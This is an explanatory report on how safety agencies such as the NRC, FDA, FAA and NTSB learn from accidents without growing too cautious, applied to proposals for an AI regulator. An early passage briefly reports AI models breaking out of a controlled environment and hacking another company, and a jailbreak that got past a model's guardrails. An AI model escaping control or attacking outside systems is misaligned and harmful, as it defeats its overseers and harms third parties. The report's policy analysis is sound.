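# How AI Oversight Agencies Can Learn from Disasters Without Becoming Too Cautious to Act

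## How safety regulators learn from accidents, and why AI raises the question now

Safety regulators are public agencies that try to keep useful but dangerous activities, such as flying passengers or running nuclear reactors, from hurting people. Many of their rules began with an accident. A plane crashes or a reactor overheats, investigators work out why, and the agency changes its requirements to prevent a repeat. Some critics complain that the restrictions that follow a disaster never go away, even when they block things that would do good, while others complain that the restrictions weaken over time and that within a generation nobody at the agency remembers what they were for.

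In June 2026 this old dispute came up in the debate about artificial intelligence. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an independent AI safety agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, replied that the NRC had blocked nuclear power.

At the time, Washington was handling a dispute over AI safety without any such agency. The Trump administration had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the AI company Anthropic, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned officials of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's guardrails (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily, arguing that the flaw was narrow. Once the controls were in place, it shut off public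 access everywhere because it could not block only foreign users. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get past the guardrails, which security experts thought might be impossible to give. The government dropped the controls eighteen days after imposing them. Representative Lori Trahan complained that there had been no law, process or oversight.

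No public body had the standing job of finding out whether the government had stopped a real hazard or held back a useful product for nothing. By July the administration was considering an independent regulator, Claims Journal (2026) reported, after technology leaders complained about these ad hoc interventions. The year also brought a new kind of accident. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company, and the hack led to the bill described in the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

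### The four jobs of oversight

"An agency like the NRC" can mean several things, because safety oversight combines four jobs. The first is setting rules in advance for everyone in an industry. The second is licensing, under which nobody may start an activity until the agency approves it. The third is inspecting companies and penalizing those that break the rules or the terms of their licenses. The fourth is investigating accidents, which is hard to combine with the other three because an honest investigator may find that the company followed every rule and that the rules themselves were bad.

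American agencies divide these jobs in different ways:

- The NRC regulates commercial nuclear power plants and other civilian uses of nuclear material, such as nuclear medicine. It does all four jobs: NRC's *How We Regulate* covers rulemaking, licensing, inspection and the daily review of accidents and other reportable incidents.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, mostly on the strength of clinical trials that the company has run. It also reviews many medical devices and diagnostic tests, inspects factories, and collects reports of side effects once a product is on the market.
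- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety standards for civil aviation and certifies aircraft designs, airlines and pilots. It can fine those who break its rules, and it runs air traffic control as well.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. According to the NTSB's *Who We Are and What We Do*, it determines the probable cause and issues recommendations to prevent a recurrence. It cannot order anyone to follow them.

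The NTSB is the standard example of an independent investigator. It finds the causes of accidents but doesn't write rules or punish anyone, though it does hear appeals when regulators act against a pilot's or mariner's certificate. When the board began work in 1967, it received its funding and administrative support through the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. According to the reference entry *National Transportation Safety Board*, a 1975 law cut all ties between the board and the department.

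The NRC was also created by separating two jobs, in this case promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from it. From 1954, the law required its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, to do both, while it also made nuclear weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties were incompatible within one agency, and that the priority given to weapons and promotion gradually damaged public confidence in its safety work. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to handle only regulation.

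Set against these four jobs, the proposals for AI look less alike than their shared appeal to the NRC suggests. In September Khanna (2026) asked for an agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", and by the end of that month he had a bill in outline. The agency would write safety rules, license both the training and the deployment of models, and audit the most capable ones, reports Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Her account has nothing about who would investigate accidents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), also starts from the NRC and would give his commission powers to investigate, make rules and impose civil penalties. On licensing, though, he notes only that the commission "might" have the authority and that the matter is not clear. A good deal hangs on that choice, because an agency that must approve everything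 in advance can do harm simply by being slow. (Other members of Congress want to go further than either: ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a plan that would also pause the development of advanced systems.)

### Lessons and errors

In this report, a lesson is a change in an agency's rules, staff practice or equipment requirements that the agency made because of an accident, and that someone can trace back to it. Suppose a child slips on wet tiles at a public swimming pool, and the manager lays rubber matting and writes the reason in the logbook. This change is a lesson, but without the note nobody could say in ten years whether the pool needed the matting.

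A restriction becomes ossified caution when it stays in force, or keeps growing, after the evidence for it has weakened or it has begun to do more harm than good. For example, the owners of a swimming pool might ban diving after a swimmer hits the bottom, then keep the ban after they deepen the pool two years later.

A single decision can go wrong in two ways. A wrong approval allows something that does more harm than good, as when a pool opens a new slide that breaks several wrists in the first month. A wrong refusal blocks or delays something that would have done more good than harm. For example, a pool might stay shut through a heat wave because a manager hasn't signed off on a clean water test, so the local children swim in the river instead. If one of them drowns, few people will think to blame the closure.

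An agency can make either error even if it reasons well, because both depend on outcomes. Given the same evidence, a stricter agency will make fewer wrong approvals but more wrong refusals. To reduce both, an agency needs to know more, and accidents are one of the main ways it learns. In principle, then, the lessons of an accident can justify loosening a rule as well as tightening one. The dispute is largely about why loosening seems to happen so rarely.

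### From an event to a rule, and afterwards

In an invented but ordinary case, a backup pump at a nuclear plant fails to start during a routine test because a relay has stuck. Nobody needs the pump that day, so this is a near miss, an event that caused little or no harm but could foreseeably have caused much more.

The lesson can be lost immediately if the plant replaces the relay and tells no one. Plant staff may not report the event because they see nothing worth reporting or fear a penalty. If they do report it, it goes to NRC staff who review incidents daily and look for trends over longer periods.

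Investigators then have to find the cause. The relay may have been a single defective part, come from a bad batch, or corroded under an inadequate maintenance schedule. An investigator who concludes only that "the technician should have noticed" misses most of what the event could teach. But blaming every relay over a certain age on the evidence of a single failure could lead to an overly broad rule. The NRC uses the term "generic issue" for a safety problem that affects more than one licensed facility, and it matters a great deal whether the stuck relay counts as one.

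If it does, the agency can respond more or less forcefully, by sending plants a notice, revising its guidance, or amending the regulations. An amended regulation is the most likely to outlast the people who wrote it, but it is also the hardest to undo. A rule that the pump must start within a set number of seconds will still work when the technology changes, whereas a rule that prescribes a particular relay may bind plants long after better relays exist. Applying a new requirement to plants that are already approved or under construction is called backfitting. It can be expensive, and an NRC advisory committee reviews proposed backfits that affect many plants before they take effect.

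Next, people have to put the rule into practice. Technicians test the relays, and inspectors check that they do. At this stage the lesson can weaken even if the text of the rule doesn't change, because the test becomes a formality or the people who understood its purpose leave. (ProPublica counted 443 departures from the NRC and 57 arrivals under the second Trump administration.) The rule can also become stricter in practice than it is on paper, if cautious inspectors and plant managers each add their own safety margin and nobody feels entitled to remove it.

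The last step is to review later whether the requirement is still worth having, which is hard to judge. If no relay has stuck for twenty years, either the rule is working or modern relays do not stick, and the record looks the same in both cases. An agency that guesses wrong will scrap a rule that was preventing accidents or keep one that prevents nothing. The NRC's list of its activities has an entry for the committee that examines proposed backfits, but no separate entry for reviewing old requirements, which falls under the general heading of amending regulations.

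### How far the comparison with AI holds

The stages above show why nuclear power and medicines are imperfect models for AI. A reactor stays in one place under a known operator, and a relay that sticks in one plant may well stick in its neighbor, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy, and she lists the usual objections: AI is digital and hard to detect, it develops fast and unpredictably, and experts disagree about its risks. Some of these objections concern nuclear weapons more than power stations, so they count for less against a domestic safety regulator. Medicines differ from AI in other ways. A drug is a fixed substance that its maker tests on patients with a particular disease, while developers keep altering an AI model after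 release, users find purposes for it that nobody tested, and the model can take actions of its own. For such reasons, an opinion article from Liccardo's House office argues that a safety standard that rises as industry practice improves would suit AI better than a fixed one. Hatz still thinks the nuclear comparison is worth making, partly because it is useful to learn that a policy would not carry over to AI.

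Other agencies are also worth studying. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored federal agencies on measures such as how many restrictions their regulations contain and how heavily they have fined large companies. The NRC, the FDA and the FAA all ranked in the top 5 percent overall, but the Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin. The NRC was only about average on fines against large companies. These measures are crude (several just count words in the regulations), and the study offers them as a way to pick cases for closer examination.

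AI resembles early nuclear power more than the mature nuclear industry in how little experience regulators have to draw on. Walker and Wellock describe regulators in the mid-1950s who had too little operating experience to write universal standards, so they judged each reactor separately. People were already raising both of today's complaints, that regulation stifles a new technology and that regulators who want to promote it may misjudge its risks. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the atomic energy commissioners, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Soon afterwards the commission granted a construction permit for a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own expert advisers, and critics in Congress asked whether its wish to promote the industry had swayed its judgment of the risk. Libby voiced his worry more than two decades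 before the accident at Three Mile Island, so fear of overregulation, at least, arose without a disaster to prompt it.

### Three views of the problem

One view is that disasters make regulators too cautious, because officials take the blame for wrong approvals but hardly ever for wrong refusals. On this view, each accident adds restrictions that stay in place through the quiet years that follow. A second view is that regulators forget what disasters taught them, because it gets harder to justify spending money and effort on a danger that nobody has seen lately. A third view is that good design can let an agency remember those lessons and still act quickly, because both failures come from arrangements that lawmakers can change, such as who investigates accidents and who has to justify an old rule.

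The most basic disagreement is over whether a neglected lesson hardens into a rigid rule or is forgotten. Both could happen. A swimming pool can keep a diving ban for thirty years, even after everyone has forgotten the shallow basin that prompted it. So evidence that an agency's rulebook kept growing does not show whether its staff remembered the reasons for the rules.

People also disagree about which error is worse, and the answer may depend on the technology. Approving a medicine late harms patients who could have had it sooner. Khanna speaks of AI as a "civilizational extinction risk", and anyone who shares that fear will accept many wrong refusals to avoid one wrong approval that could lead to extinction. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, and thinks its accidents will be small enough to recover from, will accept some wrong approvals to avoid delaying those cures.

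Scholl's reply to Khanna assumes that regulation stopped nuclear power, but reactors could have become unattractive for other reasons, such as the cost of borrowing or weak demand for electricity. The case for better design also has a weakness, since a review procedure or an independent investigator works only as long as politicians leave it alone.

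## The view that disasters make regulators too cautious

Scholl's complaint about the NRC is an old one, and critics of the FDA have developed it most fully. They begin by arguing that people maimed by a drug the FDA approved are easy to identify. Their families testify in Congress, newspapers print their photographs, and anyone can find out who signed the approval. But when the FDA holds back a drug that would have saved people, they die of the disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have cured.

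Politicians and the public react far more strongly to victims they can see. The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 account of how Washington received criticism of the FDA, gives the example of mining. People will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but little, per life saved, on making mines safer. (As he points out, the same bias produces too little protection when the people whom a lax rule will hurt are the anonymous ones.)

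Officials then learn that they are more likely to get into trouble for approving a drug than for failing to approve one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, told senators that hearings to criticize drug approvals had become so frequent that the agency had not tried to count them, but that he could not find one in the agency's whole history about a failure to approve. A reviewer who notices this will ask for one more study. Seidman mentions a partial exception, the Parkinson's drug L-dopa, which the FDA seems to have approved partly because Congress took an interest.

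The last step explains why the restrictions stay. An official who lifts one takes the blame for the next accident and gets no credit if nothing happens. A large firm that can afford the requirements may not push to remove them if its smaller rivals can't afford them. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had made new prescription drugs costlier and riskier to develop, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms.

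### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Most of these babies were in Europe. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, judged the tests inadequate and blocked it, for which President Kennedy gave her a medal.

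Americans took thalidomide even though it was unapproved, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigation" with almost no supervision. By Seidman's account, 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, including at least 624 pregnant women, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had got it from American sources. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

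Since 1938 a company had had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within sixty days. Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices, misleading advertising and the poor evidence that many drugs worked would probably have led to no law without thalidomide. After the disaster, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people. They still had to show that the drug was safe, but they also had to prove with well-controlled trials that it worked. The FDA gained control over advertising claims, and automatic approval after sixty days effectively ended.

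Some of these changes are plainly lessons of thalidomide. The controls on human testing address the case of the 1,200 doctors, and the end of automatic approval meant that safety no longer depended on one stubborn reviewer. The requirement to prove effectiveness is harder to trace to the accident, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. Kefauver's hearings had already raised the problem of ineffective drugs, and the disaster led Congress to act on it. Critics can fairly say that the scandal led to a restriction it did not justify. The FDA answered that nobody can judge a drug's safety without considering its effectiveness. Its commissioner told Congress in 1964 that under a dictionary definition of "safety" he would have had to take insulin off the market.

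The burden on companies grew. Seidman cites the applications that one manufacturer, Parke-Davis, submitted for new products: 27 pages in 1938, 430 pages in 1958, 12,370 pages in 1962 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, in 1968. Most of the increase came after 1962, but applications had already grown almost thirtyfold between 1958 and 1962, so the 1962 amendments can't explain all of it.

### Peltzman's estimate and the objections to it

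In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the amendments had cost. His study is still the starting point for critics: *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which argues that the FDA does more harm than good, begins its evidence with the years before and after 1962. (It goes on to compare the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with "off-label" ones, where doctors prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that the FDA has not reviewed.)

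The number of new drugs did fall sharply. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas count 233 new chemical entities (compounds never marketed before) from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand for medical care, such as the number of prescriptions. He used it to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 under the old law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. To estimate the amendments' benefits, he looked for signs that doctors had previously wasted money on useless new drugs. If they had, demand for a new drug should have fallen over its first four years as doctors learned that it was useless. Demand hardly fell, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent.

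According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that consumers gained about $100 million a year from buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. Peltzman was more tentative about safety, but he thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide disaster to get major advances sooner.

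His argument is weakest in attributing the whole shortfall to the law. Thalidomide also frightened doctors, patients and companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Others thought that the discoveries of the 1950s had used up the easy opportunities, or that better science would have led companies to run more safety tests anyway. The FDA argued that the number of important drugs had held steady and only trivial ones had disappeared. The FDA's objection looks weak because, according to Grabowski and his colleagues, most academic lists of important drugs also show a decline, and new drugs' share of total sales fell from 20 percent to 5.5 percent.

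Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control to separate the law's effect from other causes. Thalidomide had hit Britain directly, and British companies could draw on the same science, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. New drugs became rarer there too, but many of the missing ones were American discoveries, which the American rules may have delayed. The researchers therefore compared how many home-grown drugs each country produced relative to its research spending. They found no statistically significant change in this measure when Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, in sharp contrast to the United States after 1962. They had only eleven years of British data and could have missed a real effect, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole American decline to fear or a shortage of discoveries left to make.

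William Wardell, a pharmacologist, made the case drug by drug. He compared the medicines on sale in the two countries between 1962 and 1971 and judged that the United States had lost more than it gained from its greater caution. Among his examples were two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, which suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take the American equivalent. (Seidman notes that further side effects came to light after the drugs went on sale in Britain.)

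The FDA's next actions only partly fit the theory. Its staff told Seidman that a single reviewer, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, could block heart drugs. The agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Managers then reorganized the staff, and approvals resumed. In 1974 a senior official withdrew the FDA's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. So the agency noticed that it had been too cautious and corrected some of it within a few years. But the correction led to congressional hearings on whether managers had purged the people who protected the public, and a federal investigation later found that the managers had used improper methods to sideline reviewers hostile to the industry. Officials who saw this had little reason to think that loosening would help their careers.

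In the 1970s, an economist on the staff of a federal review panel concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm judgment of the amendments' overall effect on consumers, and that still seems right about Peltzman's totals. The fast approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 is easier to judge, and Mulligan (2021) finds in *Peltzman Revisited* that it had enormous net benefits. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unapproved and possibly dangerous ones, a harm of delay that the earlier debate had mostly missed.

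### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

If blame drives the FDA's decisions, we would expect the agency to demand too much evidence before approving a drug. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how much it ought to demand for each of 25 deadly diseases. A useless drug can look good in a trial by luck, and trial designers conventionally set the standard of evidence so that such a drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. With a stricter standard, more drugs that work also fail in a trial of the same size.

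An earlier version of the study, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. They choose the bar and the size of the trial that together minimize the expected harm to patients:

expected harm = ½ × N × c₁ × α + ½ × N × c₂ × β + harm during the trial

Here N is the number of people with the disease, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a working drug fails. The halves come from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not. The harm to each patient from a wrong approval, c₁, is 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. They took that figure from national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment and used it for every disease. The harm to each patient from a wrong refusal, c₂, is the severity of the disease, which they calculate from the deaths and disability it causes. For pancreatic cancer c₂ is 0.71, so a wrong refusal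 is about ten times as bad as a wrong approval. For prostate cancer it is 0.05, so a wrong approval is slightly worse.

The 2015 version gives these thresholds, among others:

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
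| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the published version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. On the 2015 figures, the usual 2.5 percent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five.

These results support the view that regulators are too cautious about drugs for the deadliest diseases, but I would not rely on the exact numbers. The model treats rejecting a working drug as if the drug would have removed the entire burden of the disease, yet it assumes that the drug's measured effect is only an eighth of a standard deviation, which pushes the thresholds up. An average figure for side effects is also a poor measure of the danger from a drug like thalidomide, which caused a rare and terrible kind of harm.

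The results also don't clearly point to blame as the cause. An agency that feared only wrong approvals would have no reason to be too lax about diabetes. A simpler explanation is that the FDA applies one convention to very different diseases, and Montazerhodjat and Lo say that the convention came from manufacturing. The convention has lasted, and the agency's draft guidance on trials that make formal use of earlier evidence still lists controlling the rate of false approvals as the first approach to design (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

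### The hot stove effect

An agency can also become too cautious even if it isn't worried about blame. Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that anyone who learns by repeating what worked and dropping what failed will make the same mistake. People who overrate an option find out the truth because they keep trying it, but people who underrate it stop trying it and so never get the evidence that would correct their belief. This bias is strongest against risky and new options, because they are the most likely to look bad at first.

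Blame makes the trap easier to fall into. Suppose that an agency reviews a class of medical devices. An accident with one of them would kill 100 people, while refusing one would lead to 5 deaths among patients who go without it. The agency has approved 100 of these devices and seen one accident, so it estimates the risk at 1 percent, which happens to be correct. The expected harm of approving another is 1 percent of 100 deaths, or 1 death. Because its officials take the blame for accidents, the agency gives deaths from accidents three times the weight of deaths from refusals. It therefore weighs 3 deaths against 5 and approves the device.

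The next device causes an accident. The record is now 2 accidents in 101 approvals, and the agency's estimate of the risk rises to about 2 percent. The expected harm is about 2 deaths, well below the 5 lives lost if the agency refuses a device. But the agency multiplies the expected harm by three, which gives almost 6, so it refuses the next device and every one after it.

Twenty more approvals without an accident would lower the estimate to 2 in 121, or 1.65 percent, and bring the weighted harm back below 5. At the true risk, the chance of such a run is about 82 percent. But the agency no longer approves anything, so its estimate stays at 2 percent. If ten companies apply each year, the refusals lead to 50 deaths a year and prevent an average of 10. Without the blame weighting, the agency would have kept approving unless its estimate reached 5 percent.

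Real agencies are rarely so cut off from evidence. The FDA went on approving drugs after 1962, and British patients provided evidence about drugs it had not approved. The trials that the amendments required also produce knowledge, which a flat ban does not. But the problem can arise even if a regulator does not stop approvals completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners who merely try a disfavored option less often.

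Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when people learn more slowly or remember less reliably. An agency that partly forgot its accident would try the devices again. But they note that slow or forgetful learners also stick longer with options that really are bad.

### Whether procedure keeps old rules in place

A restriction might also outlive its reasons because changing a federal rule takes so much work. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and answer the important ones before it issues a final rule. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that this once simple procedure had become rigid. Since the 1970s, presidents had demanded cost-benefit analyses, and courts had begun to take a "hard look" at whether an agency had explained its reasoning and considered alternatives. He thought agencies responded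 by delaying or abandoning rules, never starting them, or using less formal methods to avoid the process.

Legal scholars call this "ossification", but it differs from ossified caution because McGarity worried about agencies that could not issue protections the public needed. His thesis supports the critics of caution only because loosening a rule usually takes the same procedure as making one. In 1983, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled against the government for scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequately explaining why.

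Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked the claim against all 2,792 rules that the Department of the Interior proposed through this process between 1950 and 1990. If McGarity was right, the department should have produced fewer rules after 1975, dropped more of its proposals and taken longer over the rest. Its annual output instead rose by more than half, and it completed 88 percent of its proposals, compared with 89 percent before. It did slow down, finishing only about 40 percent of rules within 200 days of proposing them, compared with about 80 percent before 1976. But most still took less than a year, and fewer than 1 percent took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found little sign of ossification.

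Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had started measuring too late in the process. Agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal, to make sure it will survive in court. He cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules in which this earlier stage averaged four years and the public stage a year and a half. He also argued that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules each year with the highest stakes, and that averaging across thousands of rules hides their delays. Pierce conceded, though, that nobody had studied those high-stakes rules systematically. On this evidence, ordinary rulemaking is not paralyzed, but the big safety rules that follow a disaster may well be slow to make and to undo.

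The Interior data cover one disaster, a 1968 explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, that killed 78 miners. Congress passed a mine safety law the next year. The Bureau of Mines, which typically proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972. This is the burst of new restrictions that the critics describe, although it came before the period when procedure is supposed to have become more rigid. The rest of their argument depends on how many of those rules later outlived their usefulness, which a count of new rules doesn't measure.

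### What the critics would do instead

Peltzman wanted to repeal the 1962 amendments. A more general proposal is to let companies sell products without prior approval and make them pay for any harm afterwards. No official would then have to approve a product and take the blame if it caused harm, and the company that profits from the product would pay for its accidents. This works only if the payments are large and reliable. Seidman notes that patients found it difficult to sue the makers of prescription drugs. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a similar point about AI, arguing that the biggest firms can treat penalties as little more than a routine expense.

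Others would keep licensing but set a deadline, after which the product goes ahead unless the agency has objected. Delay would then carry a risk for officials too. The 1938 law set a deadline of this kind, sixty days, which was in force when Kelsey reviewed thalidomide. A less determined reviewer might have let the time run out. Deadlines can also give companies leverage over the agency. AI Now says that fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's work, and that the FDA has to report to those companies on whether it met its deadlines.

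A third idea is to accept approvals from other trusted countries, which would have given Americans the British heart drugs years earlier. It would also give an agency caught by the hot stove effect the outside evidence it lacks. The obvious objection is that other countries had let thalidomide onto the market, but Britain had not really approved it. Before 1963, Britain only required companies to register a new drug, and the main check on safety came after the drug was on sale. Wardell preferred a compromise in which selected doctors and hospitals would get new drugs early and monitor patients closely.

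The main reply to all these proposals is that some harms can't be undone or compensated. A court can award money to a child born without arms, but it can't give the child arms. The extinction that Khanna fears would leave nobody to sue or pay. Defenders of faster approval answer that the death of a patient waiting for a drug is also irreversible. Lebergott told the senators that the only choice is between one set of deaths and another.

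That answer is good for medicines, where either error usually kills a limited number of people, but much weaker where one accident could kill a vast number. Suppose an accident in the device example would kill a million people instead of 100. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, approval would cause an expected 100 deaths and refusal 5, so the agency should refuse even if it gives no extra weight to blame. If the risk is 1 in a million, approval would cause an expected 1 death, and the agency should approve. The agency could not tell which of these risks it faced from twenty uneventful approvals, or even a thousand.

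## The view that regulators forget what disasters taught them

A regulator can also become too relaxed when nothing goes wrong. On the second view, a disaster makes an agency more careful, but the effect wears off. The people who remember the accident retire, the precautions start to look like a needless expense, and staff stop taking them seriously even if the rules remain in force. People who hold this view think forgetting is more common than excessive caution. It is also harder to notice, because a lapsed precaution does no visible harm until it is needed.

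The best recent evidence for this view comes from a midair collision near Washington. On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB investigators found that the FAA could not show that it had done the yearly safety reviews its own rules required. The FAA had also failed to act on years of data on close calls near the airport and had turned down a warning system that the NTSB had wanted since 2008.

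### How an agency loses a lesson

The simplest cause is staff turnover. When the people who wrote a rule leave, the reason for it is often forgotten, even though the rule remains. Helicopters passed the airport on a charted route along the Potomac, at no more than 200 feet. Three Army pilots told NTSB investigators they had assumed that anyone who stayed below the charted altitude would be clear of airliners. FAA officials testified that the routes were never meant to ensure this, and a helicopter at 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on one of the runways. Pilots knew to "hug the shoreline", which kept them further below the jets. But an instructor called this "tribal knowledge", and the battalion had nothing in writing about how close to stay, so the knowledge could be lost when experienced pilots left.

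Long periods without a disaster erode what regulators know, even if no staff leave. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave a small example in written testimony (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). After an accident, the FAA is supposed to test the controllers involved for alcohol within two hours and for drugs within four, but its staff did not fully understand the requirements. Homendy warned that any new procedure would have to hold up despite staff turnover and how rarely it is needed. In a more serious case, FAA managers had to review every helicopter route chart once a year, but the agency could produce no record of a review for the Washington chart. The NTSB concluded that such reviews would have given the FAA a chance to spot the danger.

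If an agency's staff steadily forget their last accident, they will remember less of it when the next one happens as the industry becomes safer and accidents become rarer. As an invented example, suppose that staff lose a tenth of what they still know about the last accident each year. They will have 59 percent of that knowledge left at the next accident if accidents come every five years, but 12 percent if accidents come every twenty.

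A third cause is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. They recorded it openly, but the damage seemed more acceptable each time the shuttle came home safely. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then NASA expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

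The shuttle had flown 24 times before that launch. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38 percent of the time, so the record was weak evidence of safety. This is roughly the reverse of the hot stove effect, because an organization that carries on gets reassuring evidence almost every time until a disaster happens.

Controllers in Washington had a similar experience. They routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding airliners. The NTSB thinks this had worked so often that the controller on duty did not expect it to fail. Yet between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of an airplane 348 times. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025. The staff who reviewed them were mostly checking whether anyone had broken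 a rule, and they classified none as a near midair collision.

After a near miss in 2013, the control tower formed a working group on helicopters. Tower staff identified a danger spot where the collision later happened and proposed changes to the helicopter routes, but the FAA's air traffic organization resisted. The staff remembered the danger but could not get anyone above them to act.

Pressure from industry can have the same result. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) describes the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in 2010. The service tried more than once to make drilling companies submit "safety cases", documents explaining how they would keep their operations safe. The industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked these attempts. The service also collected royalties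 on the oil, and its officials' pay depended partly on how fast they issued licenses.

Finally, an agency may receive a written recommendation and decline to follow it, as the FAA is free to do with those from the NTSB. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the NTSB sent the FAA 25 recommendations. According to Homendy's (2026) *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, the NTSB closed ten with the FAA's action rated unacceptable, and an eleventh was still open with the same rating seventeen years after the crash.

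### Five regulatory disasters compared

Black, a law professor, compared five disasters that regulators existed to prevent. An independent inquiry had investigated each one in detail.

| Disaster | Harm | Some of the regulatory failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky buildings, New Zealand, 1990s–2000s | Losses of up to NZ$11.3 billion | Several bodies shared responsibility for approvals; pressure to hold down building costs |
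| Buncefield fuel depot, England, 2005 | Explosion and a vapor cloud over two motorways | Two agencies barely shared information; inspectors concentrated on known defects |
| Royal Bank of Scotland, 2008 | £46 billion government rescue | Supervisors trusted the bank and rewarded it with lighter supervision |
| Deepwater Horizon, United States, 2010 | 11 deaths and a four-million-barrel oil spill | Rules did not cover deep-water methods; the regulator depended on the industry's success |
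| Pike River coal mine, New Zealand, 2010 | 29 deaths | Two mining inspectors for the whole country; repeal of the old mining rules |

She found six kinds of cause, which operated alone or together:

- the incentives of the people involved
- the way the organizations worked, and the complexity of the system around them
- weak or contradictory methods of regulation
- misunderstandings of the problem
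- poor communication
- misplaced trust and weak accountability

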